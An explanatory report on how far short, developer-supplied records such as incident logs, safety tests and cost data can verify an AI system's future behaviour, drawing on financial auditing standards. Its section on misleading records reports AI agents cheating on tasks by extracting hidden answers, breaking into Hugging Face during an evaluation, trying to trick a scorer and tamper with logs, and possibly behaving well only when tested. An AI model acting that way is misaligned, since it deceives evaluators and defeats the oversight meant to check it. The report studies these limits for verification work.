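# Verifying AI system behaviour from short periods of developer-supplied data

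## What a short record is asked to prove

Developers of AI systems often back a claim about a product with a few weeks of their own records, such as safety test results, incident logs and itemised costs. The buyer, insurer, regulator or auditor who receives the records usually wants to know about a later and much longer period. Verification from short records means deciding how much of the claim the data support, and for how long. Many of its methods come from older fields, mainly financial auditing and the reliability testing of software and vehicles.

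This kind of verification matters because developers hold most of the relevant data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot settle whether the most capable systems can be trusted, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It recommends giving independent auditors access to the confidential material. At the end of September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies and the evaluators agree that the science is still far from ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend.

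### An invented support agent

In an invented example, a developer sells a customer-support agent, an AI system that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds without a person approving each step. A prospective buyer asks for evidence, and the developer supplies records from 28 days in which the agent handled 400,000 tasks. The incident log contains no severe incidents, meaning failures as serious as sending one customer's personal data to another. The developer also itemised the costs of 10,000 tasks, which averaged $0.42 per task. At the start of day 15, halfway through the tasks, a new version of the agent replaced the old one.

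The buyer wants to conclude that over the next 12 months severe incidents will stay below 1 in 100,000 tasks and the average cost below $0.50. The records cover only four past weeks, though at first glance they seem to support both conclusions.

The *window* is the period the supplied records cover, here 28 days. The *claim period* is the later period the conclusion is meant to cover, here the following 12 months. The buyer wants a period conclusion, a finding that something holds throughout a stated period. This requires more evidence than an as-of conclusion, which describes a system on one date.

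*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The natural unit is tasks for a support agent and miles for a driverless car. Calendar days are a poor substitute, since an agent might handle a dozen tasks in 28 days or several million. Exposure also depends on the type of failure. An agent can misdirect a refund only in tasks where it can issue one, so the exposure for that failure may be well under 400,000.

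A *version* is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, safeguards and serving software (which runs the model and delivers its answers). Changing any of these creates a new version, even if the product keeps its name. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that scaffolding, the code that builds a model's prompts and manages its steps, can significantly alter performance even when the model stays the same. The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing its flagship model, the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The window in the invented example therefore holds two shorter records, one for each version, and the buyer will use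 the newer version or a successor.

The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions a system encounters, and how often each occurs. For the support agent, it would include the share of refund requests, the languages customers write in, the load at busy hours, and how often somebody tries to trick the agent into a payout. Two buyers can run the same version under very different profiles, and so can one buyer at different times of year, such as March and December.

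### What the records contain

In a safety test, a tester chooses the input. NPR describes researchers putting a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analysing its responses, sometimes to find out what it can do and sometimes to look for bad behaviour. Each entry should identify the system's version and settings, the scenario, what the system did, and the verdict. For the invented agent, an entry might record that a tester posing as a customer asked for another person's address, the agent refused, and an automatic grader marked the attempt as a pass.

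The verdict is the least firm part of the entry because it depends on how attempts are graded. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. A buyer who receives a score without the grading rule can't tell how cheating was counted. Scores can also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier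 runs.

In an incident log, by contrast, users supply the inputs, and an entry is made only when somebody or something notices a failure. An entry for the invented agent might give a time on day 9, a task number and the older version, and then record that the agent promised a refund outside company policy, that the customer complained, and that a reviewer graded the incident as minor. The absence of severe incidents depends on that grading. It also depends on detection, because the log looks the same whether a failure went unnoticed or never happened. The log also needs a count of tasks, since the number of incidents can't be interpreted without knowing how many tasks the agent handled.

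Cost records are easier in one respect, because every task has a cost and so each itemised task adds a measured value. A hypothetical entry could list the task number, the version, the charge for running the model, the charge for searching the order database, and the cost of staff time if the agent handed the customer to a person. But the buyer would also want to know two things the entry doesn't show: how the developer picked these 10,000 tasks out of 400,000, and whether abandoned or repeated attempts count towards the total.

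### Three reasons a record misleads

A record may hold too few events. A failure that occurs on average once in several hundred thousand tasks can be missing from the hypothetical window by luck, and the log would look just as clean as that of an agent that never fails this way. How much a clean log rules out can be calculated, assuming the system does not change. Important judgments can also rest on small samples. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model was already too capable for most of the relevant tests, so the judgment rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

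Those 16 people worked for the developer, which raises a different problem, that the supplier selects or shapes the record. The supplier can do this without being dishonest, because someone has to decide when the period begins, what counts as severe and which tasks to itemise, and that is usually the supplier. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

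Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic.

AI agents could also interfere with the record themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

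The remaining reason is that systems and their uses change, so a complete and honest record of a past system can still be a bad guide to a later one, or to the same one used by different people. Brundage and colleagues list adjustments to the model, changes in the surrounding software and shifts in user behaviour, and warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". The invented agent changed during the 28 days on record. The buyer cannot tell from those days how often it will change over the next 12 months, or whether the buyer's customers will ask for the same things.

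These reasons are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Another month of logs would reduce the role of chance, but it would not correct for a developer who grades too leniently, and it would give the system more time to change partway through. An independent check of the grading would help with leniency but not with the shortage of events.

Barnett and Thiergart made a related demand of safety tests in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argued that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Without that, they thought, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They conceded that many of the assumptions could not yet be justified well. The buyer in the invented example would rely on at least three assumptions: that the log recorded the severe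 incidents, that the itemised tasks resemble the others, and that next year's agent and customers resemble those of the past fortnight.

### The time and access that outside testers get

An independent tester helps with selection, but only to a limited extent, because the tester usually works briefly and on the developer's terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often get much less, and that with three weeks or less they usually lack the time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. They add that longer testing also has a drawback, because the model may change so much before release that the tested version is no longer close to the released one.

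Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, spent three working days testing an early snapshot of the model. The institute looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It cautioned that the model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught, and that the tests covered a limited number of scenarios. The institute later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. This addresses the concern that the snapshot might have behaved differently from the final version, but not the concern that sabotage might be too rare to appear in the tests.

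Apollo Research, another outside tester, received one snapshot of the same model on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but remarks that this was probably a test appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and in its summary in the system card it asks readers not to count the testing as evidence in either direction. Apollo was right, since a clean result means little when the model may be behaving well because it is being tested.

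Outsiders had far better access in the Hugging Face investigation, again for a short time. According to METR's full report (2026), two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI still set the period in scope, and sources differ on the dates. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, gives July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives June 26 to July 13. Anyone counting incidents per day would need to know which dates apply.

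These cases seem fairly typical. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days to test a model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single capped connection to the model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Most have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot examine the model's internal workings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received the model's raw reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published findings. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it still advises the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

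Longer arrangements began to appear in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six METR employees with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes announcements that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

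## What auditing standards accept from part of a period

Financial auditors routinely test a company for part of a year and then give an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. Auditing standards set out what auditors can conclude from this partial evidence. That depends largely on whether the conclusion is about a single date (an as-of conclusion) or a whole period (a period conclusion). Anyone who verifies an AI developer's records has to choose between the two before looking at the data.

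These standards govern financial reporting and the controls of companies that provide services to other companies, not the behaviour of AI systems. Applying them to a support agent is therefore an analogy, and parts of it do not hold.

Auditors test *controls*, which are procedures that prevent errors and fraud or catch them in time. Examples include a rule that a second employee must approve large payments and software that rejects an invoice with no matching order. In the invented example, the support agent has two safeguards that can be treated as controls. The refund cap is ordinary code that looks up a limit in a table and blocks any larger refund. The privacy check is a second AI model that reads each draft reply and holds it back if it contains another customer's personal data.

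### As-of and period conclusions

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* (2007) covers the audit of a company's internal control over financial reporting, which the auditor combines with the audit of the company's financial statements. The auditor often tests the same controls for both, but the two audits need different amounts of evidence.

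The opinion on internal control is given as of a single date, normally the last day of the financial year. Paragraph .B2 requires evidence that the controls worked for "a sufficient period of time", which may be shorter than the year. The PCAOB does not specify a number of days. In the audit of the financial statements, an auditor who can rely on a control may do less checking of individual transactions. In that case, paragraph .B4 requires evidence that the control worked during the entire period for which the auditor relies on it.

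The difference arises because an auditor giving an opinion on a control as of December 31 needs only enough operating history to show that the control works in practice, whereas a year's revenue includes sales from every month. If a control failed in April, the April sales may be wrong even though the control worked in December.

Many other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues. Paragraph 11 of *ISA 330*, the standard on how auditors respond to risks, requires auditors to test a control at the particular time, or throughout the period, for which they intend to rely on it. A single date is enough if, for example, a company counts its stock once a year, on the last day. The auditor then needs evidence that the controls over the count worked on that day.

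In the invented example, a verifier could aim for an as-of conclusion that the refund cap and the privacy check were working on day 28. An insurer that has to pay for losses from the 28 days would want a period conclusion for the whole window. The buyer wants a conclusion about the next 12 months, but neither kind of audit opinion covers the future. The "entire period" in paragraph .B4 is over, or nearly over, when the auditor signs. A verifier could therefore give a period conclusion about the claim period only at its end, after collecting evidence during it.

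An audit of controls also does not estimate how often bad outcomes occur, and the buyer needs that rate to know whether severe incidents will stay below 1 in 100,000 tasks. The PCAOB even allows auditors to judge whether a weakness creates a reasonable possibility of error without stating a percentage. The buyer might learn from a flawless audit that the safeguards work as designed and still not know how often the agent will leak personal data.

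Good outcomes don't establish that a control works either. Under paragraph .B9, the auditor must test a control directly and cannot conclude that it is effective just because other checks found no errors. A clean result can affect only how much testing the auditor plans. This rule transfers well to AI systems. The invented incident log contains no severe incidents, but perhaps no draft reply in those 28 days contained another customer's data for the privacy check to stop. To find out whether the check works, a tester would have to give it replies that contain such data.

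### How long, how recent, and what kind of test

Under paragraph .52, testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing it closer to the as-of date, but the two can conflict. An auditor who tests from January to September has a long record that ends three months before year-end, while one who tests only in December has a recent record of a few weeks. The PCAOB asks auditors to balance the two and gives no formula. It requires more evidence where the risk is greater, and the risk depends partly on how complex the control is and how often it operates.

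The amount of evidence a short window provides about a control depends heavily on how often the control operates. The hypothetical refund cap acts on every refund, so 14 days could contain thousands of instances to examine. If a manager reviews the table of limits once a month, the same 14 days contain at most one review.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of test. Paragraph .50 ranks four kinds from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing the work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. For the invented agent, re-performance would mean submitting refund requests above the limit to the running version and checking whether the cap blocks them. The buyer could learn more about the cap from an afternoon of these tests than from four weeks of the developer's assurances.

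It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works, so a short record may only be enough to show that it fails. Several refunds far above the limit within 28 days would be enough to reject the refund cap, but 28 days without a failure might leave the question open. However, the PCAOB accepts that an effective control can have some deviations, because internal control cannot give absolute assurance.

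Companies also replace controls during the year. Under paragraph .53, the auditor need not test the old control for the as-of opinion if the new one meets the same objective and has run long enough for the auditor to test it. But an auditor who wants to rely on the old control for the earlier months should test it too.

In the invented example, this means that a verifier reaching an as-of conclusion on day 28 can ignore the older version and use the newer version's 14 days and 200,000 tasks. Only half of the 400,000 tasks in the developer's headline figure bear on this conclusion. For a period conclusion about the whole window, the verifier needs evidence on both versions, and good results from one can't make up for missing tests of the other.

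### Extending an interim test to a later date

Auditors do much of their testing before year-end. An auditor might test payment approvals up to September 30 for an opinion as of December 31, which leaves three months uncovered. *Roll-forward* is the extra work that extends the interim result to the later date. Paragraph .55 requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is necessary, and paragraph .56 lists four factors:

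- the control itself, including its risks and the results of the interim tests
- whether the interim evidence was sufficient
- how long the remaining period is
- whether internal control may have changed significantly since the interim date

If these factors suggest a low risk that the control has stopped working, questioning staff may be enough. The PCAOB otherwise treats such questions as insufficient, but here the auditor already has a solid interim test and needs only to learn whether anything has changed since.

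The international rule is similar. An ISA 330-based standard reproduced by TaxGuru requires an auditor who has interim evidence about controls to obtain evidence about significant changes to them since then, and to decide what further evidence to collect for the remaining period.

Suppose the buyer in the invented example signs the contract some weeks after day 28 and wants the as-of conclusion to extend to the signing date. The refund cap is simple, and a tester can re-run its tests with little effort. The privacy check is harder because the interim evidence on the newer version covers only 14 days. The developer released one new version during the 28 days, so another release before signing is quite likely. The buyer should at least obtain the list of releases since day 28 and repeat the main tests on the version then in use, rather than rely on a phone call asking whether everything still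 works.

A single roll-forward is a poor basis for covering the whole claim period. In the ordinary audit above, nine tested months support three further months. The buyer would be using 28 days to support 365, a remaining period 13 times as long as the tested one, or 26 times if only the newer version's 14 days count. More basically, auditors perform roll-forward after most of the remaining period has passed, when they can ask what changed and examine what happened. Nobody can do that work in advance, but the buyer can repeat it during the claim period, extending the finding a little at a time.

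Auditors must also consider information that emerges after the as-of date but before they sign the report. Paragraphs .93 to .97 require them to ask management about changes, obtain written statements, and examine documents such as internal audit and regulators' reports. The effect on their opinion depends on when the problem began. In the invented example, suppose the developer discovers on day 35 that an engineer switched off the privacy check on day 20. The check was already off on day 28, so a favourable as-of finding would be wrong. If the engineer instead switched it off on day 33, the finding for day 28 could stand, but the verifier should disclose the event. If nobody can establish the effect on day 28, the auditing rule is to give no opinion.

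### Reports on service providers

A company that outsources its payroll depends on the payroll provider's controls. The provider can hire one auditor to report on those controls to all its customers, so that each customer doesn't have to send its own. AI developers have a similar relationship with their customers, and some already supply such reports.

Auditors' reports on a service provider's controls come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the provider's description of its controls and whether they were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, and includes the auditor's tests and results. The international standard ISAE 3402 uses this division for controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports, defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, use it for controls over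 security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

According to the PCAOB, a report that contains no tests of the controls gives no evidence that they operate effectively. A Type 1 report can rest on a good design that nobody has yet tested in operation. It is therefore weaker than the as-of opinion in *AS 2201*, which requires evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before the date. Both refer to a date, so a buyer offered an assurance "as of June 30" should ask which of the two it is.

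Neither ISAE 3402 nor SOC 2 sets a minimum period for a Type 2 report. The three or six months often quoted as the minimum is a custom, though US guidance on SOC 1, the related report for financial reporting, warns that a period of less than six months is unlikely to be useful to customers' auditors. Many providers start with a short first period and then move to yearly reports. *AS 2201* has no minimum either, but paragraph .B21 tells the customer's auditor to assess the period of the tests and its relation to the as-of date, along with the scope and results of the work. A Type 2 report on a 28-day window would therefore not break any general rule, but its readers would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

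The standard also sets no fixed age at which a report expires. Under paragraph .B24, the customer's auditor should do further work when significant time has passed between the tested period and the as-of date. The auditor starts by asking the customer's management whether it knows of changes at the provider, such as new staff, different reports, altered contracts or processing errors. Under paragraph .B25, the need for more evidence depends on four risk factors: the time elapsed, the importance of the service, any errors found, and the nature of any changes. If the risk is high enough, the auditor might contact the provider, request further tests from the provider's auditor, or visit the provider to perform tests.

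Providers commonly fill the gap with a *bridge letter*, or gap letter, in which management tells customers that it knows of no material changes to the provider's controls since the tested period ended. The letter usually covers a few months at most. The provider's auditor normally does no work on it, so it carries no more weight than a written answer to the questions in paragraph .B24.

A bridge letter has a further weakness for AI systems, because a system's behaviour can change considerably while its controls stay the same. A developer could replace the model behind a support agent, keep the same release approvals, access rules and refund cap, and truthfully write that no control had changed. A useful letter would list every new version, including changes to instructions, tools and serving software, and let the customer judge which ones matter.

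A SOC 2 report on the invented developer could still help the buyer, for example by showing that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions and that the company keeps each customer's data separate. But these controls would be little evidence of whether the agent promises refunds it shouldn't. Such reports also often depend on the customer doing part of the work. Paragraph .B22 requires the auditor to check that the customer applies the procedures the provider's system depends on. If the favourable opinion in the invented developer's report depended on the buyer's staff reviewing unusual refunds, and they did not review them, the opinion would not apply to the buyer's situation.

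### Why one month's sample represents one month

Auditors rarely examine every transaction in the period they test. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, defines the *population* as the entire set of data that the auditor samples from and wants to draw conclusions about. Both ISA 530 and its US counterpart, AS 2315, require that every item in the population have a chance of being selected. For samples used to test a control, AS 2315 adds that the selection method should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit.

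This requirement lets the auditor draw conclusions from the sample about the items they did not examine. If the auditor selects 100 of March's invoices at random, every March invoice is equally likely to be chosen, so there is no particular reason to expect the unexamined ones to be worse. But no December invoice could have been chosen, so even a carefully drawn random sample from March gives no protection against December being different.

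The arithmetic is short. The error rate for a full year is a weighted average:

year's error rate = (share of transactions in March × March's error rate) + (share in the other months × their error rate)

Suppose March has one-twelfth of the year's transactions and an error rate, estimated from a sample, of 1%. The year's rate is also 1% if the other months match March, but about 4.7% if their rate is 5%. The March sample would look the same in either case. A larger sample would estimate March's rate more precisely but would still leave the rate in the other eleven months unknown.

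The buyer in the invented example is in a worse position because the claim period begins after the window ends, so the window contains no tasks from the claim period. Even if the developer itemised the cost of all 400,000 tasks in the window instead of 10,000, the buyer would know the window's average cost exactly but have no sample from the claim period. Applying that average to the claim period requires separate evidence that the same system will be doing the same kind of work, such as release records and a comparison of past and expected customers.

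The version change creates the same problem within the window. About half the tasks in a random sample from all 28 days would come from each version, so the sample would estimate the average across the two versions. If the buyer cares only about the newer version, the right population is the 200,000 tasks that version handled.

### Relying on an earlier year's test

Auditors sometimes carry evidence forward from one year to the next. The ISA 330-based text reproduced by TaxGuru requires them to decide whether this is appropriate and how long they can wait before retesting a control. The factors they must consider include the company's monitoring of its controls, the effectiveness of its general IT controls, and whether the control is manual or automated.

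ISA 330 also limits how far an auditor can rely on evidence from earlier audits. The auditor must establish, through more than inquiry, that the evidence is still relevant. If a control has changed in a way that affects the evidence's relevance, the auditor must test it in the current audit. The auditor must test unchanged controls at least once in every third audit, and must test some controls each year so that the testing is not all left to the third. To rely on controls over significant risks, the auditor must test them in the current period. The current UK edition is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2025), a 2017 revision with later updates.

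The international standard is under revision. The IAASB is taking comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until December 15, 2026. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, the draft clarifies when evidence from a previous period may be appropriate and adds guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. The assumption that automated controls are consistent causes most of the trouble with AI. In its work plan (2026), the IAASB aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027. It proposes at least 18 months between approval and application, so auditors would probably not have to use the new text before 2029.

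The PCAOB has a separate approach for automated controls, called benchmarking, because an entirely automated control is generally not subject to breakdowns caused by human failure (paragraph .B28). Unlike a clerk, who can forget to compare an order with an invoice, a program that compared them correctly last year should do so again this year if nobody has altered it.

The rule works as follows:

1. The auditor fully tests the automated control. This test is the *baseline*.
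2. In a later year, the auditor tests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs, and computer operations, and finds them effective.
3. The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline. How much evidence this takes depends partly on the strength of the company's controls over program changes.
4. The auditor considers the files, tables, data and parameters that the control uses. A program that calculates interest correctly will still give wrong answers if somebody corrupts its table of rates.
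5. If these checks are satisfactory, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the earlier tests of its operation.
6. After some time the auditor tests the control again in full and sets a new baseline.

Under paragraph .B31, the auditor first assesses whether a control suits this approach. A control is suitable if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the application seldom changes, and a reliable report shows when the company compiled its current programs. Purchased software is especially well suited when the vendor prevents customers from altering the source code.

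Paragraph .B33 does not fix how long a baseline stays valid. The auditor considers the strength of the IT controls, any changes to the programs, other related tests, the consequences of an error, and whether business conditions have changed in ways that affect the control. The PCAOB's example is a control built on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts. If the company starts recording credits as negative amounts, the control stops being effective even though its code has not changed.

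### The baseline rule on an AI system that changes

This rule gives very different results for the two invented safeguards. Suppose the release on day 15 left the refund cap's code unchanged but replaced the model behind the privacy check.

| What the baseline rule relies on | Refund cap (ordinary code) | Privacy check (AI model) |
|---|---|---|
| A match to a defined program | Met | Only partly met: the result depends on the model, its instructions and the serving software together |
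| No change since the baseline | Met, if the limit table is also intact | Fails on day 15 |
| Effective controls over changes and access | Needs evidence from the developer | Needs evidence from the developer and any outside supplier of the model |
| Consistent operation | Met | Doubtful, because the same reply may pass once and fail the next time |
| Business conditions that still fit the design | Could fail if the buyer adds a currency the table doesn't cover | Could fail with new languages or new kinds of personal data |

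The refund cap is the sort of control the rule was meant for. A verifier could test it thoroughly once, then confirm each month that nobody had changed the code or the table without authorisation, and so avoid most of the retesting. The cap would give the buyer some lasting protection even if the agent behind it changed every week. However, it limits only the size of each refund, so it would not stop the agent from paying small refunds to the wrong people.

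The privacy check fails the most basic condition, that the system has not changed. When the developer replaces the model, the baseline from the older version expires and the verifier has to establish a new one. If the developer releases a new version every two weeks, a baseline never lasts long enough to save much work. Changes may also be harder to see than in ordinary software, because a compilation date would not reveal an edit to the written instructions or a new model behind the same name. The verifier would need a record that identifies the whole version, and technical tests to detect changes the record leaves out.

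A customer that installs purchased software on its own computers can often see when an update arrives. If the vendor instead runs an AI model on its own servers, the vendor can change the model at any time, even though the customer cannot. The customer's inability to make changes therefore doesn't keep a hosted model stable, as it does an ordinary purchased program. A copy of an openly available model that the customer runs itself would be closer to what the PCAOB had in mind.

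Variable outputs are a subtler problem than frequent releases. For ordinary code, a few well-chosen tests can show how the control treats each type of transaction. But a privacy check that stops a forbidden reply only nine times out of ten could easily pass the same few tests. A baseline is still possible for such a check, but it would have to be a success rate measured on a stated mix of replies, with a margin of error. The verifier could carry that rate forward as long as the version and the operational profile stay the same, and would have to confirm that customers are still sending similar requests.

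When releases are frequent, a verifier might examine the release process instead of individual versions. Suppose the invented developer puts each new version through a fixed set of safety tests and blocks any that fail. The process can stay the same as versions change, so an auditor could reach a period conclusion about whether the developer followed it. This seems the most promising use of audit methods for fast-changing systems. However, the 28-day window contains only one release, so the verifier could observe the process only once, compared with twelve times in a year of monthly releases. The value of the conclusion would also be limited by the quality of the tests, which is why auditors assess the design of a control as well as its operation.

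### The warning about later periods

Paragraph .85E of *AS 2201* requires auditors to state in every report on internal control that projecting a finding to later periods carries the risk that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions", or that compliance with policies or procedures may deteriorate. The PCAOB requires this wording even when the auditor found no material weakness and had a full year of evidence.

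Both risks could arise in the invented example. Conditions would change if customers found a new way to trick the agent into a payout. Compliance would deteriorate if the staff who review unusual refunds became busy and began approving them without reading them. Either could happen without a new version of the agent, so the warning would still be needed even if the developer promised to leave the system unchanged for 12 months.

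With suitable tests, a verifier could give the buyer an as-of conclusion about the newer version's safeguards on day 28 and use roll-forward to extend it to the contract date. The contract could then require the developer to report every release and allow the verifier to test on dates the developer does not know in advance. Paragraph .61 recommends similar unpredictability from one audit year to the next. After 12 months of this, the verifier could give the buyer a period conclusion. On the day of signing, the buyer would have to treat any statement about the whole claim period as a forecast.

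## Checking the developer's record before using it

A forecast about the claim period can be no better than the developer's record it is based on. Before calculating anything, a verifier should find out who chose the window and when, whether the record covers all use, what counts as an incident, who classified the incidents, whether entries can be traced back to raw logs, and whether each entry has a version label. Even a record that passes these checks may lack incidents that people reported late or never noticed.

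### What auditors must check in a company's own information

When auditors use information from the company they are auditing as evidence, paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires them to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. The international standard, ISA 500, has almost the same requirement, which is paragraph 9 in the UK edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020).

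A log is accurate if its entries describe what happened, and complete if it contains everything that belongs in it. Accuracy and completeness need separate tests. The FRC gives the example of debts to suppliers. If an auditor suspects that a company has overstated these debts, it makes sense to check the recorded ones. If the auditor suspects that the company has understated them, that check is irrelevant because the missing debts are not in the records. The auditor has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements instead.

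For the invented support agent, a verifier can test the incident log's accuracy by picking an entry and looking up the task it describes. To find missing incidents, the verifier has to start outside the log, with customer complaints, refunds paid or the raw conversations. The log contains no severe incidents, which are the buyer's main concern, so the verifier can check for them only in these outside sources.

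The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source, when the auditor obtains it directly, when it consists of original documents, and when the company has effective controls over it. It adds that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality, so a longer log would not make up for lenient grading.

Companies also give auditors information they received from others. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, paragraph .10A requires auditors to understand the source of such electronic information and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets them skip the separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that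 changes made the information unreliable. An AI developer might similarly pass on its cloud supplier's bills or complaints forwarded by a client. It is often simplest to ask the supplier or client for a copy.

The IAASB (2026) is revising ISA 500 and ISA 330 together. It says the drafts strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable, but rely on general principles rather than rules for particular technologies. Auditing standards therefore probably won't specify what an AI agent's log must contain.

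### Who chose the window, and when

Suppose severe incidents average one a month, occur independently of each other, and are equally likely at any time. The probability that a given month has none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The probability that at least one of 12 months has none is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)¹² ≈ 99.6%

A developer that can choose which month of the past year to supply can therefore nearly always supply a clean one. Even with only three months to choose from, it has a 75% chance of finding one. The record would be misleading even if the chosen month's log were complete and every entry in it accurate.

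The hypothetical buyer wants fewer than 1 severe incident per 100,000 tasks. An agent exactly at that limit would average four in 400,000 tasks, and a window of that size fixed in advance would contain none only about 2% of the time. If the agent handled 400,000 tasks every 28 days and the developer could choose among the 13 such windows in a year, at least one would have no severe incidents about 21% of the time. Letting the developer choose the exact start date would raise that chance further, because the window could begin the day after one incident and end the day before the next.

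The verifier should ask when the developer chose the dates and what it already knew then. It is safest for the verifier to name the window before it begins. For records that already exist, the verifier can choose the dates, or request everything since the product's launch and use the developer's chosen weeks only as part of it. A developer may have a good reason for starting the record late, such as a new version, but it should then be able to show the release record and supply data for every day since the release.

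The FRC notes that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain time, so auditors may have to ask a company to keep it. A buyer should ask the developer to do the same at the start of negotiations, because a developer that deletes raw conversations after 30 days could have nothing left to check by the time the contract is ready.

### Whether the record counts all the use

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tasks, so errors in the task count matter as much as errors in the incident count. The developer's figure of 400,000 tasks might include internal tests, automatic retries, or conversations that customers abandoned after a greeting. Including these makes the rate look lower, even though they add little opportunity for a severe incident.

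A record that leaves out some of the system's use can be equally misleading. Suppose 100,000 of the tasks came from clients whose contracts forbid the developer to read their conversations. The developer would learn of an incident in those tasks only if the client reported it. The verifier could count those tasks separately, or exclude them from the exposure and their incidents from the incident count, but shouldn't keep them in the total while assuming that nothing went wrong in them.

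A good check compares the task count with a number produced for another purpose. For example, the agent's refunds should match payments in the accounts, and its model usage should roughly match the supplier's bill. Usage will rarely match exactly because one task can involve many calls to the model, but if the bill shows twice as much use as the task log, the developer should be able to explain the difference. Sequential task numbers also help, since gaps show where entries may be missing.

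### How the developer defined and classified incidents

The rule for counting failures can change a result more than the system's behaviour does. In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty for the same set of attempts. An evaluator could also exclude the cheating attempts, which would measure performance only on the rest.

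The same choice arises in ordinary safety tests. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to trick the invented agent into an improper refund. The agent refuses 900 times, pays 20 times, and hands the customer to a human employee 80 times. Its score is 98% if handoffs count as successes, 90% if they count as failures, and about 97.8% if the tester excludes them. None of these rules is obviously wrong, so the buyer needs all three counts and needs to know whether the developer chose the rule before seeing them.

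A small change to the definition of a severe incident can remove every such incident from a log. The developer might count a privacy failure as severe only if the customer who received the data complained, or only if the data included a full address. 400,000 tasks would contain four severe incidents at the buyer's limit, so reclassifying four entries as minor could make an unacceptable record look clean. A verifier should read the definition, ask for earlier drafts, and apply the buyer's definition to the entries that the developer rated just below severe.

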